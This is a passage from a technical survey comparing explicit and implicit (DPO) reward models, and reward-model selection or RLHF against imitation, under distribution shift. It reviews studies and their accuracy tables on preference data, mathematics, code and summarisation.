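*On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* reported the first systematic test. Lin and colleagues fine-tuned three language models in five settings. The models were Gemma-2B, with 2 billion parameters, and Gemma-7B and Mistral-7B, with 7 billion each.

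In three of the settings, they trained both kinds of reward model on one preference data set and tested them on five others. The training sets were UltraFeedback, in which GPT-4 chose between answers from several language models; Chatbot Arena, in which people voted between two chatbots; and HH-RLHF, in which people chose between replies from the assistant Claude. The test sets also included summaries of Reddit posts and answers that drew on web searches. Moving from one data set to another changes both the prompts and the answers. It often changes the judge too, so some of the lost accuracy may reflect differences in the judges' tastes rather than a failure to generalise.

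The explicit reward model beat the implicit one in 52% of comparisons on held-out pairs from the training data set, and in over 90% on the other data sets. Across all the tests under distribution shift, the implicit reward model was 3 percentage points less accurate on average and 7 points less accurate at worst.

Averaging the nine combinations of language model and training set gives these ranking accuracies, in per cent:

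| | Same data set | Other data sets | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit reward model | 76.6 | 66.3 | 10.3 |
| Implicit reward model | 76.7 | 63.5 | 13.2 |

The shift lowered both models' accuracy by far more than the 3 points that separate them. The explicit reward model lost about 39% of its advantage over chance, and the implicit one lost about 49%. The explicit reward model is therefore more robust, though it is not robust in absolute terms.

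The figure of over 90% also makes the result look more uniform than it is. For Gemma-2B, Lin and colleagues report accuracy on each test set separately, and the explicit reward model did better in 11 of the 15 shifted tests, or 73%, so the higher figure presumably counts averages over the five test sets. The explicit reward model trailed in the other four tests by at most 1.3 points, while its leads reached 5 points. Those large leads came under heavy data shifts, such as when a model trained on HH-RLHF ranked answers from Chatbot Arena.

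Lin and colleagues used the two remaining settings to try to separate prompt shift from response shift, testing only Gemma-2B. For prompt shift, they trained on summaries of Reddit posts and tested on summaries of news articles, with preferences from the same group of human labellers. For response shift, they kept UltraFeedback's prompts but had a different language model, LLaMA3-8B, write new answers, which GPT-4 then compared. The implicit reward model did worse in both settings. The response-shift test isolates response shift because the prompts come from the same source. The prompt-shift test isolates prompt shift less well, since summaries of news articles also read differently from summaries of Reddit posts.

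Lin and colleagues then checked whether the difference in ranking matters for training a policy. They started with a Gemma-2B policy that they had trained with DPO on UltraFeedback. They then gave it two rounds of online DPO on a new set of prompts, a procedure they call iterative DPO, once with an explicit reward model labelling its answers and once with its own implicit reward doing so. AlpacaEval, a test of instruction following, then compared the policy's answers with GPT-4's and corrected for the judge's tendency to favour longer answers. The win rates, in per cent, were:

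| Labeller | Before DPO | After DPO | Round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit reward model | 5.88 | 10.09 | 13.56 | 13.86 |
| Implicit reward model | 5.88 | 10.09 | 11.02 | 11.13 |

Labels from the explicit reward model raised the DPO policy's win rate by 3.8 points, compared with 1.0 for labels from the implicit reward model. So a lead of a few points in ranking accuracy can produce a proportionally larger difference in how much a policy improves. Lin and colleagues ran this experiment with one small language model and give no error bars, so the exact ratio means little. But the experiment is the part of their work closest to practice, where new prompts and a changing policy both give the labeller inputs unlike its training data.

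### Separating the output layer from the reference policy

Swamy and colleagues added a third model in an appendix to *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* to separate the two ways a DPO model differs from an explicit reward model. This model scores an answer by its log-probability alone, with no reference policy. They compared all three models on held-out preferences between Reddit summaries, using validation likelihood, which is the probability a model assigns to the choices people made. Random guessing would score 0.5 on this measure.

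| | Pythia 1.4B | Pythia 2.8B |
|---|---|---|
| DPO (token probabilities, with reference policy) | 0.526 | 0.545 |
| Token probabilities, no reference policy | 0.567 | 0.598 |
| Explicit reward model | 0.593 | 0.610 |

If we take these figures at face value, the reference policy accounts for most of the gap between DPO and the explicit reward model. Removing it closes about 60% of the gap at the smaller size and about 80% at the larger. The separate output layer accounts for the rest.

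However, validation likelihood depends on how far apart a model's scores are as well as on their order. The DPO models used β = 0.05. If one of them ranked every pair correctly, but the log-ratios of the two answers differed by only 2, the Bradley-Terry formula would give each correct choice a probability of σ(0.05 × 2) = 0.525. A likelihood of 0.526 is compatible with anything from near-guessing to perfect ranking. The explicit reward models also used ten times the learning rate of the other two types, and the model without a reference policy used a smaller β than DPO.

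The accompanying best-of-N experiment avoids the problem of scale because selecting the highest-scoring answer uses only the order of the scores. Swamy and colleagues generated up to 25 summaries of each post with SFT and DPO policies, then used each kind of reward model to select one. With enough candidates, the win rates followed the same order as in the table, with the explicit reward model first, token probabilities without a reference policy second, and DPO third. Selecting among a DPO policy's samples with its own implicit reward also improved its results, so the policy contained some information about summary quality that was not reflected in a single sample, but selection with the explicit reward model worked much better.

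Swamy and colleagues describe the best-of-N test as out of distribution, but like their other experiments, it shifts only the responses. More importantly, the explicit reward model already had an advantage on held-out human pairs, where there was no shift. They suggest that a model that separates familiar answers more clearly will probably do the same with unfamiliar ones, but acknowledge that this does not explain the original advantage.

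Lin and colleagues found no such difference on familiar data when they averaged over data sets, but individual results varied. On UltraFeedback, the explicit reward model led by about 2.7 points with both Gemma models, and the two reward models were level when Mistral-7B was the language model. On HH-RLHF, the implicit one led by 3.6 points with Gemma-7B. Whether a gap exists before any shift seems to depend on the data and the language model. This matters for interpreting every result under shift, because a reward model that scores lower after a shift has not necessarily generalised worse if it also scored lower before.

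### Two released models with one backbone

*RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026), a more recent comparison, uses a different kind of preference, in which no answer is best in general and the prompt determines which one fits. Each of its 1,097 items has four answers to the same basic question, each in a different style, and a matching prompt for each style. In one item, the question is what armed robbery means. A terse, formal answer fits a prompt from someone drafting legal documents, and a chatty, detailed one fits a prompt from someone who wants help explaining the subject to teenagers.

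Zhou and Li tested 24 reward models, including an explicit one and a DPO model from the Tulu 3 family, both built on the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The explicit reward model ranked 62.7% of pairs correctly and the DPO model 55.4%. When picking the right answer out of four, the explicit model was correct 39.3% of the time and the DPO model 31.1%, compared with 25% for guessing. On the mathematics and coding items, the explicit model ranked 59.2% of pairs correctly and the DPO model 54.1%.

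Every answer in the test is right for one prompt and wrong for the others, so a scorer that ignored the requested style would rank exactly half the pairs correctly. The DPO model did only slightly better. But an explicit output layer does not guarantee a better score. Another explicit reward model, built on Mistral-7B, scored 50.0%, while the best one scored 70.0%. That 20-point gap is far wider than the 7 points between the two Tulu models. The mathematics and coding items are also weaker evidence about reasoning than their subjects suggest, because Zhou and Li kept only correct solutions and varied their style.

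### Checking answers without being able to write them

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* that the simple-checker hypothesis is the wrong explanation for why explicit reward models outperform implicit ones. According to that hypothesis, implicit reward models do worse because they must also learn to generate responses.

Their argument begins with a definition. A reward model is a verifier with margin δ if it scores every correct answer to a problem at least δ higher than every wrong one. Razin and colleagues prove that an implicit reward model can be such a verifier even if its policy's chance of writing a correct answer is no more than

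e^(δ/β) × the reference policy's chance

For example, if β = 0.1 and δ = 0.5, the factor is e^5, or about 148. If the reference policy solves a problem once in a million attempts, the new policy can rank every correct answer above every wrong one and still solve the problem only about once in 6,700 attempts. This is possible because the implicit reward depends only on the ratio of the two policies' probabilities. So if the reference policy's chance of success shrinks very fast as problems get longer, the verifier's chance may too.

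The factor e^(δ/β) grows quickly with the margin δ. At δ = 1 it is about 22,000, which would turn one success in a million attempts into one in about 46. Each correct answer's probability has to grow by at least e^(δ/β) times as much as any wrong answer's, so the odds of writing a correct answer must rise by at least that factor. An implicit reward model that separated all right answers from all wrong ones by a wide margin would therefore become a much better generator. But ranking accuracy depends only on which answer scores higher, so a tiny margin is enough to rank answers correctly.

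The proof constructs a suitable policy but doesn't show that training would find one. Razin and colleagues tested this with Hamiltonian cycles, which are closed routes through a network of points that visit each point exactly once. Checking a proposed route is easy, but no known method finds one quickly in every large network. Each prompt described a network, the preferred answer was a valid route, and the rejected answer listed the same points in an order that did not form one. Of the two reward models trained from Pythia-1B, the explicit one ranked 98.0% of new pairs correctly and the implicit one 99.3%. When asked to write routes, the policy behind the implicit reward model produced no valid ones, even for networks in its training set.

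This is a clear counterexample to the idea that an implicit reward model must be able to generate what it verifies. However, the task may suit implicit reward models unusually well. An invalid route contains a step between two unconnected points, and the mistake appears at the token that names the second point, where a token-by-token score can penalise it. A written solution in which each sentence looks plausible and only the conclusion is wrong might be harder to verify. The near-perfect accuracies also mean that both models had enough data, so the experiment gives little evidence about which would learn faster from less.

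### Why implicit reward models follow particular words

Razin and colleagues derive a different explanation by working out how training on one preference pair changes the score of an answer outside the training set. To simplify the mathematics, they train only the last layer and freeze the rest of the network, which turns a prompt and an answer into a list of numbers h, the hidden representation.

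For an explicit reward model, one training step changes the score of a new answer in proportion to

h(new) · (h(preferred) − h(rejected))

The dot product is positive when the new answer's representation is closer to the preferred answer's than to the rejected answer's. An answer's words affect the dot product only through this representation. Language models tend to represent similar meanings in similar ways, so training on a pair can raise the score of a new answer that shares the preferred answer's meaning but none of its words.

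For an implicit reward model, the change is a sum of similar dot products, one for each pairing of a token in the new answer with a token in a training answer. Each dot product has a coefficient that depends on the two tokens. The coefficient is positive when the tokens match and likely to be negative when they differ but either would fit in the other's place.

A one-word example shows the reason. Suppose a prompt asks whether the model agrees with a statement, and the policy gives "Yes" a probability of 50%, "Sure" 30%, "No" 10% and "Nope" 10%. Training on a pair in which "Yes" beats "No" raises the last layer's raw score for "Yes" by one small unit and lowers that for "No" by one unit. The other raw scores stay where they were. But probabilities have to add up to one, so the model in effect subtracts the average change, 0.5 × 1 − 0.1 × 1 = 0.4 units, from everything:

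| Answer | Change in raw score | Change in log-probability |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | +1 | +0.6 |
| Sure | 0 | −0.4 |
| No | −1 | −1.4 |
| Nope | 0 | −0.4 |

"Sure" means the same as "Yes", but its probability falls by exactly as much as that of "Nope". Both had an implicit reward of zero before training and their rewards are still equal after it, so training on the preference pair does not help the implicit reward model rank them. An explicit reward model would probably score "Sure" above "Nope", provided the underlying language model represents "Sure" as similar to "Yes".

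Razin and colleagues prove a general version of this result. They assume that the hidden representations are frozen and that each answer is one token. An implicit reward model then ranks pairs of answers that never occurred in training with an accuracy of exactly 50%, however long it trains and however good the representations are. An explicit reward model trained for long enough correctly ranks every pair that is ranked correctly by the linear rule separating the preferred and rejected training representations by the widest margin. Both models fit the training data perfectly. The result doesn't guarantee that the explicit reward model will do well, because its accuracy depends on the frozen representations.

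The assumptions are strong, since developers normally train the whole network and answers contain many tokens. The theorem also concerns new answers rather than new prompts. Razin and colleagues cite a proof by Im and Li that, under similar conditions, implicit reward models can generalise well to new prompts if the possible answers stay the same. A test in which every answer is the letter A, B, C or D would therefore not expose this weakness, even if all its images were new.

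To see whether the effect survives ordinary training, Razin and colleagues wrote four replies that agree with a statement and four that disagree, then trained explicit and implicit reward models on four small language models to score the agreeing replies higher. Both types ranked these replies perfectly on new statements. When the replies were reworded without changing their meaning, the explicit reward models still ranked every pair correctly, but the implicit ones ranked only 2% correctly. This is far worse than guessing, so training had pushed the scores of the reworded replies in the wrong direction. The training data contained only eight distinct replies, which did little to make the implicit reward models learn anything more general, so a varied data set should produce a milder effect.

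### Results by kind of shift

Razin and colleagues' main experiments used such data. They trained explicit and implicit reward models from six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, once on UltraFeedback and once on RewardMATH, a set of preferences between solutions to mathematics problems. For token-level shift in chat, GPT-4.1 paraphrased all the answers in the UltraFeedback test set or translated them into French or Spanish. Average ranking accuracies, in per cent, were:

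| Training data | Test | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | Held-out pairs | 75.2 | 64.6 |
| UltraFeedback | The same pairs, paraphrased or translated (token-level shift) | 66.5 | 60.2 |
| UltraFeedback | Mathematics and code (domain shift) | 62.1 | 72.0 |
| RewardMATH | Held-out pairs | 97.1 | 97.2 |
| RewardMATH | Mathematics pairs from another benchmark (token-level shift) | 98.8 | 51.5 |
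| RewardMATH | Chat and code (domain shift) | 50.5 | 51.7 |

The explicit reward models ranked more accurately under both token-level shifts, as the theory predicts, but the chat results do not show that they were more robust. Paraphrasing and translation lowered the accuracy of the explicit reward models by 8.7 points and that of the implicit ones by only 4.4. The explicit models also lost a slightly larger share of their accuracy above chance (35% against 30%). They remained more accurate because they had started about 11 points ahead. Razin and colleagues attribute that initial lead to token-level shift as well, arguing that held-out answers resemble the training answers in content but use different words. This is reasonable, but it makes the theory harder to test because almost any new text then counts as a mild token-level shift.

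The initial lead is also suspiciously large. On the same data set, Lin and colleagues' implicit reward models ranked 75% to 82% of held-out pairs correctly, compared with 64.6% in this experiment, while the explicit reward models in the two studies had much closer scores. The studies used different language models, but the DPO training settings may also have been less favourable in the later study. If so, the experiment overstates how poorly implicit reward models do on chat.

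The mathematics results show a real difference in robustness. The two types of reward model were equally accurate on held-out pairs, but on the second benchmark, a part of RewardBench, the accuracy of the implicit ones fell almost to chance while that of the explicit ones didn't fall. It is less certain that wording caused the drop, because the second benchmark is a separate collection of problems and solutions, not a rewording of the first. The explicit models did better on it than on their own held-out pairs, so its right and wrong solutions must be easy to tell apart, perhaps by some feature other than correctness.

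Under domain shift, the explicit reward models had no advantage. After training on mathematics, both types were close to guessing on chat and code, so neither had learned much that transferred. After training on chat, the implicit reward models were 10 points more accurate than the explicit ones on mathematics and code. Razin and colleagues' theory predicts only that explicit reward models should have no particular advantage under domain shift. It does not predict the implicit models' lead, and they leave the reason for it to future work.

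Earlier results from Lin and colleagues make this lead look less dependable. They tested Gemma-2B reward models on the reasoning section of RewardBench, which also consists of mathematics and code problems:

| Training data | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 83.0 | 71.7 |
| HH-RLHF | 70.3 | 65.0 |
| Chatbot Arena | 62.0 | 73.6 |

The explicit reward model won by 11 points when trained on the data that Razin and colleagues used, but the implicit one won by about as much when trained on Chatbot Arena. Razin and colleagues included RewardMATH among their tests and averaged over six language models, so both sets of results can be correct. Together they suggest that neither type is consistently better when a reward model trained on chat is applied to reasoning, and that the choice of training data and base model can change which type does better.

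When a reward model trains a policy, how widely it separates its scores matters as well as its accuracy. Razin and colleagues found that explicit reward models separated scores more widely than implicit ones in every row of their table, after correcting for differences in scale. Their earlier work had shown that wider separation helps reinforcement learning make progress. The separation was wider even on mathematics and code after training on chat, where the explicit reward models were less accurate than the implicit ones. In that case, faster progress under the reward model could just as well mean faster over-optimisation.

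### Two explanations compared

The token-level account and the simple-checker hypothesis both predict that explicit reward models will usually rank better, so that result alone doesn't distinguish them, but they differ on where the advantage should appear. Under the simple-checker hypothesis, implicit reward models fail because they have to learn a complicated generator, so the gap should be wide on tasks where writing an answer is much harder than checking it. Finding Hamiltonian cycles is such a task, and the explicit reward model had no advantage there. Under the token-level account, implicit reward models fail because they follow particular words, so rewording the answers should be enough to expose the problem even when the task is trivial. The agreement experiment confirmed this prediction on a task where writing an answer is no harder than checking it.

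The token-level account of the gap in ranking accuracy has better evidence than the simple-checker hypothesis. Some of its experiments tested it more directly, by changing the wording while keeping the meaning fixed. Razin and colleagues also tested two other possible causes, the reference policy and the implicit reward model's use of representations from partway through the answer, and found that neither explained the gap. This is hard to reconcile with Swamy and colleagues' finding that removing the reference policy closed most of the difference in likelihood. Part of the disagreement may come from the measures, since likelihood depends on the scale of the scores and accuracy does not, but removing the reference policy also improved their best-of-N results.

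The simple-checker hypothesis is stronger as an explanation of why policies improve more through a reward model than through direct training on the same preferences, which is the question it was first meant to answer. Razin and colleagues concede that a generation-verification gap may contribute to that difference. Their theorem shows that an implicit reward model can verify answers without generating them, but a DPO policy has to generate answers. They suggest that reliance on particular words could also make DPO policies worse, but they do not test this.

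The two accounts conflict most when answers are very short. Under the simple-checker hypothesis, the explicit reward model should lose its advantage when answers are one word long. But Razin and colleagues' theorem covers one-word answers, and it gives the explicit reward model its greatest possible advantage when the words did not appear in training. The two-word summary experiment seems to favour the simple-checker hypothesis, but it measured the quality of a policy's summaries, not ranking accuracy. A better test would be to train both kinds of reward model on one-word answers and have them rank words that never occurred in training.

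Neither account explains why implicit reward models sometimes do better on mathematics and code. Part of the reason, speculatively, may be that a policy's token probabilities retain some of the base model's information about which solutions are plausible, while an explicit reward model's new output layer, trained on chat, has learned to score tone and helpfulness. This can be only part of the reason at best, because subtracting the reference policy's log-probabilities should remove most of the base model's information.

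### Ranking accuracy is not answer quality

Lin and colleagues write that an implicit reward model's effectiveness "directly implies the optimality of the learned policy". The Hamiltonian cycle experiment shows that this is too strong, because a model that ranked 99.3% of pairs correctly could not write one correct answer. Lin and colleagues' iterative DPO experiment is better evidence about answers, but it tests what a policy learns from a labeller on new prompts. It doesn't show that when an implicit reward model ranks poorly, the policy it came from also writes poor answers. Zhou and Li trained no policies with the reward models they tested, and they caution that gains on reward model benchmarks may not carry over to the policies that developers train with those models.

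A model can also rank answers poorly and still produce good ones. In the agreement experiment, the implicit reward models ranked reworded replies almost entirely backwards. Yet the same training had raised the probabilities of the original agreeing replies relative to the disagreeing ones, so a policy could still express agreement by using those. Sensitivity to wording is therefore a serious defect in a model that labels or selects other models' answers, because it has to recognise all the phrasings they might use. It may do little harm when the model answers questions itself, since it then needs only one good phrasing.

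## Using a text reward model on new inputs: selection and training against imitation

Comparison (b) is between answers rather than rankings. It can test a policy that only imitates example answers against one that also uses a reward model, either to select among its answers or to train it further. If reward models handle new inputs better, the performance of the policy with a reward model should drop less when the inputs change. Experiments on text have often found that a reward model still helps after a shift, but this is a weaker result than a smaller drop.

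### Summaries and instructions

Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, built three summarisation systems from LLaMA 7B. The first was an SFT policy trained on about 120,000 Reddit posts with summaries. They also trained a reward model on about 64,000 comparisons between summaries. The second system used the reward model to pick the best of 16 summaries from the SFT policy, and the third was the SFT policy after further training with PPO against the reward model. GPT-4 compared each system's summaries with reference summaries, both for Reddit posts and for news articles.

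Best-of-16 had the highest win rate on both Reddit posts and news, followed by RLHF and then SFT. All three win rates were much lower on news, by similar amounts. Best-of-16 dropped as much as SFT, so the reward model added about as many points on news as on Reddit posts but did not make the system more robust.

The reward model's ranking accuracy fell only from 75.8% to 71.6%. Human labellers also agree with each other less often about news summaries (about 66% of the time, against 70% for Reddit posts), so Kirk and colleagues think the reward model may not have deteriorated at all. They attribute the whole decline of best-of-16 to the SFT policy that writes the candidates. This would fit the common view, since the scorer transferred and the generator did not, but it compares a ranking accuracy with a win rate, and the win rate depends on the judge. In a check on 25 news articles, GPT-4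 preferred the SFT policy's summary to the reference 8% of the time, while human labellers did so 30% of the time. For the RLHF policy, the figures were 24% and 30%, so RLHF had a large advantage on news when GPT-4 was the judge and none when people were. Twenty-five articles are too few to settle the matter, but the disagreement leaves it uncertain how much the SFT policy declined on news.

For instruction following, Kirk and colleagues used existing models from the AlpacaFarm project and two shifted test sets. The milder one, AlpacaEval, draws instructions from a range of public data sets. The harder one, Sequential Instructions, asks for several connected steps, such as summarising the Cold War, explaining its outcome and discussing its significance today. On both familiar and unfamiliar instructions, RLHF beat best-of-16, which beat SFT. On AlpacaEval, the three systems' win rates against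 reference answers fell by about the same amount, although the win rates of RLHF and best-of-16 in direct comparisons with SFT each rose by about 3.5 points. On Sequential Instructions, RLHF's win rate fell much less than SFT's.

That last result is the study's best evidence that RLHF is more robust, but it is weak evidence about reward models. Best-of-16 is the only one of the three systems that uses the reward model on the test instructions. If RLHF did better because the reward model scores unfamiliar answers well, best-of-16 should have benefited at least as much, yet Kirk and colleagues single out RLHF. RLHF may have done better because it trains the policy on its own answers, or because RLHF policies tend to write longer answers, which a judge could prefer when an instruction has several parts.

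The systems also learned from different data. The SFT policy was not trained on the preference comparisons, so part of its disadvantage may come from having less information. A DPO policy trained on the same comparisons would have been a fairer baseline.

### What RLHF does to the choice of answers

RLHF made the policy's answers to the same input much more alike. Kirk and colleagues sampled 16 summaries for each of 500 posts and measured how much the summaries of each post differed. In experiments with OPT, an older family of language models, the largest SFT policy scored 0.79 on wording diversity and the corresponding RLHF policy scored 0.07. On diversity of meaning, the scores were 0.45 and 0.06. At this model size, summaries of different posts remained about as varied as before RLHF. A stronger KL penalty, which should keep the policy closer to the SFT model, reduced diversity further.

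Selection needs varied candidates, so the policy that gives the best single answer may be a poor source of them. Kirk and colleagues suggest using SFT policies to generate the candidates.

### Training on easy problems and testing on hard ones

The experiments above depend on a judge because summaries have no correct answer. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, didn't have this problem because they used MATH, a collection of 12,500 competition math problems in five levels of difficulty. They trained policies and reward models on levels 1 to 3 and tested them on 500 problems from all five levels. They did this because people may one day be unable to label the hardest problems, and a reward model trained on easy ones could then supply the missing supervision.

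The policies and reward models started from Llemma, a language model for mathematics with 7 or 34 billion parameters. The training solutions came from two collections, PRM800K and MetaMath. GPT-4 wrote the PRM800K solutions, and people labeled each step. ChatGPT wrote the MetaMath solutions, and an automatic method called Math-Shepherd labeled the steps.

The table shows the percentage of test problems the SFT policies solved with a single answer and with a majority vote over 256 answers.

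| Policy training | 7B, PRM800K | 7B, MetaMath | 34B, PRM800K | 34B, MetaMath |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All levels, one answer | 20.6 | 31.4 | 25.6 | 35.4 |
| Easy levels, one answer | 19.8 | 30.0 | 24.8 | 32.2 |
| All levels, majority vote | 36.2 | 41.6 | 46.4 | 45.6 |
| Easy levels, majority vote | 36.0 | 42.4 | 46.0 | 43.4 |

Leaving the hard problems out of training lowered scores by at most 3.2 points. On the hard test problems alone, the 7B policies trained on easy levels did better than those trained on all levels, solving 12.2% against 9.9% with PRM800K and 14.9% against 13.7% with MetaMath. Judging from the reported scores, the test contained about 262 hard problems, so the differences are only about six problems and three problems, which could easily be chance. Even so, there is no sign that the shift hurt the imitating policies.

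### Selection with a scorer trained on easy problems

Sun and colleagues trained outcome reward models, process reward models and a combined type that learned from both kinds of label. They preferred to use these models for weighted voting, which adds up the scores of all solutions that reach the same final answer and picks the answer with the highest total.

In one of their examples, a robot needs 2.5 hours to travel a kilometre and crosses a hallway in 90 seconds, and the question is how long the hallway is in metres. The policy gave the wrong answer, 36, in 139 solutions and the right answer, 10, in 99. But the reward model's scores added up to 11.3 for the wrong solutions and 23.7 for the right ones, so the weighted vote chose 10. The most common mistake was mixing up the units, and the reward model gave solutions with that mistake low scores.

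With 1,024 solutions per problem, the 34B models reached 52.5% on the whole test. The easy-trained 34B policies in the table reached 43.4% and 46.0% by plain majority vote, using a quarter as many solutions. Weighted voting consistently beat plain voting on the same number of samples. Best-of-N, in which the reward model alone decides, did only about as well as plain voting, and Sun and colleagues suspect over-optimisation. The reward model was therefore most useful when combined with the policy's own consensus.

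The combined reward model gave the best results on PRM800K. The outcome and process models performed about equally well, though the process model was slightly better on hard problems. The process model judged steps more accurately than the outcome model but whole solutions less accurately. On balanced test sets, where guessing scores 50%, it judged 80.4% of steps and 63.5% of whole solutions correctly, compared with 64.3% and 71.7% for the outcome model and 79.8% and 74.4% for the combined model. On MetaMath, adding outcome examples didn't help much, perhaps because Math-Shepherd already derives its step labels from final answers.

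### Did the scorer lose less than the generator?

Weighted voting helped more on hard problems than on easy ones. This result doesn't establish the conclusion Sun and colleagues draw from it, that evaluators generalise from easy to hard better than generators do.

A scorer can improve a vote only when the right answer is among the samples but losing. In the hallway problem, right solutions needed an average score 1.4 times that of the wrong ones to win, and their average was about three times as high. On an easier problem where the right answer already wins the vote, even a perfect scorer adds nothing. As problems get harder, the gain from using a scorer can therefore grow even as the scorer gets worse at telling right solutions from wrong ones.

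The comparison also needs a reward model trained on all levels, selecting from the same samples as the one trained on easy levels. For the policies, the performance lost to the shift is the difference between training on easy levels and training on all levels, measured on the same hard problems. The selection results that Sun and colleagues plot all use reward models trained on easy data, so they show a useful gain but not how much the reward models lost to the shift. Since the policies lost almost nothing, the reward models had little room to lose less.

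A smaller experiment on programming problems gives a better idea of how the scorers held up, because it also reports how often at least one of the 16 programs was correct. Sun and colleagues trained Code Llama policies and outcome reward models on introductory problems and tested them on harder ones as well. The share of the possible gain can be worked out from their figures (in per cent of problems solved):

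| | One attempt | Best-of-16 | Perfect selection | Share of possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, introductory | 11.0 | 19.0 | 39.0 | 29% |
| 7B, interview level | 1.6 | 5.0 | 9.3 | 44% |
| 34B, introductory | 19.0 | 30.0 | 44.0 | 44% |
| 34B, interview level | 5.3 | 10.7 | 18.3 | 42% |

The reward models achieved about as large a share on interview problems as on the kind they had trained on. With 16 candidates, unlike with two, the share also depends on how rare correct programs are. Correct programs were much rarer at interview level, which should make selection harder, so the result is evidence in the reward models' favor. But it rests on few solved problems, since 5.0% of the interview set is 15 programs. At the still harder competition level, the systems solved too few problems to support a conclusion.

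The imitating policies also generalized to harder problems here. With a single answer per problem, those trained on easy problems solved 3.0% and 6.0% of interview problems, while those trained on all difficulty levels solved 2.3% and 5.0%.

### Reinforcement learning with the same scorer

Sun and colleagues also used the process reward models to train the 7B policies. Each policy began with SFT on easy problems. The table gives the percentage of easy and hard test problems solved with a single answer.

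| Further training | PRM800K: easy | PRM800K: hard | MetaMath: easy | MetaMath: hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.2 | 12.2 | 44.1 | 14.9 |
| PPO on easy problems, rule-based reward | 42.0 | 14.1 | 50.8 | 15.3 |
| PPO on all problems, rule-based reward | 42.0 | 10.7 | 50.8 | 13.4 |
| PPO on all problems, process reward model plus known answers to easy problems | 45.4 | 14.9 | 53.8 | 16.0 |

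Training with the reward model gave the best results in every column, even beating the third row, where the program also had the correct answers to the hard problems. The second row, which involves no reward model, also beats the third on hard problems. Sun and colleagues regard the reward model's result as a striking success for easy supervision, and in one sense it is, but most of the advantage over the third row seems to come from not rewarding the policy for final answers to problems that were too hard for it.

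On hard problems, the reward model's contribution is the difference between the second and fourth rows, which is about two problems out of 262 in both data sets. The improvements were larger on easy problems, where there was no shift in difficulty.

In one case, training on hard problems scored by the reward model lowered accuracy on hard problems. Iterative DPO on MetaMath, with the process reward model helping to choose the preference pairs, solved 16.0% of hard problems when trained only on easy ones. When trained on all problems, with the reward model scoring the hard ones, it solved 10.7%, or about 14 fewer problems. The same reward model helped PPO slightly, so the training method matters at least as much as the reward model's ability to transfer. Sun and colleagues also chose when to stop training by accuracy on validation problems from all five levels, so the procedure used some answers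 to hard problems.

### Policies trained on easy data

The small losses of the imitating policies in these experiments are not peculiar to MATH. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, measured how much of the benefit of hard training data a model gets from easy data:

supervision gap recovered = (Easy − Unsupervised) / (Hard − Unsupervised)

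All three terms are accuracies on hard test questions, measured after training on easy data, after training on hard data, and without training. If a model solves 50% without training, 60% after training on hard data and 58% after training on easy data, then training on easy data recovers 80% of the gap.

The main experiments used Llama-2 with 70 billion parameters and four sets of questions. For example, the model learned from high-school science questions and answered college ones, or learned from arithmetic problems with two or three steps and solved problems with six to eleven. Training on easy data usually recovered between 70% and 100% of the gap, across seven definitions of difficulty. Hase and colleagues suggest that training on easy questions mainly draws out knowledge the model already has from pretraining, and that this works whatever the difficulty of the examples. They add that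 performance may begin to decline when the test questions are much harder than the training ones.

The results from Sun and colleagues fit this range. Their policies recovered between 78% and 91% of the gap on the full test, if few-shot prompting (showing the model a few worked examples without training it) is used in place of the unsupervised model. On the hard problems alone, the 7B policies would recover more than 100%.

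One of Hase and colleagues' methods froze the language model and trained a single linear layer to score each answer option, much as an explicit reward model does, then chose the option with the highest score. The good results held for this method as well as for those that trained or prompted the model to answer, as expected if models that score answers and models that produce them rely on the same knowledge from pretraining. This makes it less likely that scoring has a general advantage under this kind of shift, though any such advantage should be smallest on multiple-choice questions.

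### A policy and a reward from the same demonstrations

None of these studies gave the imitating policy and the reward model exactly the same information. Inverse reinforcement learning can do so, because it infers a reward from the same demonstrations that an SFT policy would copy. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar, 2025) applied this idea to written reasoning.

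Their reward model learns to tell good solutions from bad ones. The good ones are the expert's solutions and any solutions by the policy that reach the expert's final answer. The bad ones are the policy's other solutions and copies of the expert's solutions with errors inserted. Using some of the policy's own text on the good side stops the reward model from simply recognising the expert's style. If it considers a token good with probability D, the token's reward is

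log D − log(1 − D)

The policy then trains on this reward while the reward model keeps learning from the policy's new solutions. The reward model scores only the last token in the sparse version, every fifteenth token in the interval version, and every token in the dense version.

Fanconi and colleagues tested three language models on arithmetic (GSM8K), mixed academic questions (MMLU-Pro) and medicine (MedReason). Each cell gives the accuracy of the SFT policy and then that of the policy trained with the sparse reward, in per cent:

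| | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama3.1-8B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 70.1 / 85.8 | 66.6 / 80.6 | 76.6 / 90.4 |
| MMLU-Pro | 48.1 / 48.5 | 47.2 / 43.3 | 53.9 / 55.6 |
| MedReason | 65.4 / 67.1 | 79.5 / 77.6 | 67.4 / 68.9 |

Training with the learned reward scored higher than imitation in seven of nine cases, but only the three arithmetic results are clear. The other four leads are below 2 points, and each score has a margin of error of about 2 points. The arithmetic demonstrations are also the only ones that people wrote. All three models had already been through instruction training, and copying human solutions may have damaged their existing arithmetic skills. The original models' scores would show how much of the 14 to 16 point lead in arithmetic comes from improvement through the reward and how much from damage caused by imitation.

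Denser rewards were less reliable. With a reward on every token, Qwen2.5-7B solved 38.4% of the arithmetic problems, far fewer than the SFT policy did. In some runs the learned reward rose while accuracy did not.

The reward models were also used to choose among 16 solutions from the policies they had trained. They beat a random choice in 26 of 27 settings, with a median gain of 2.5 points. The largest gain, 17.4 points, was for the damaged arithmetic policy, which still reached only 55.7%, well below a single attempt by the SFT policy. Random choice is a weak baseline, since majority voting is a tougher comparison that also needs no reward model. In a separate test on SFT samples, Fanconi and colleagues found that selection by reward worked best with few samples, that majority voting caught up as the number grew, and that voting weighted by reward did best overall. Sun and colleagues had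 also found that weighted voting was the better way to use a scorer.

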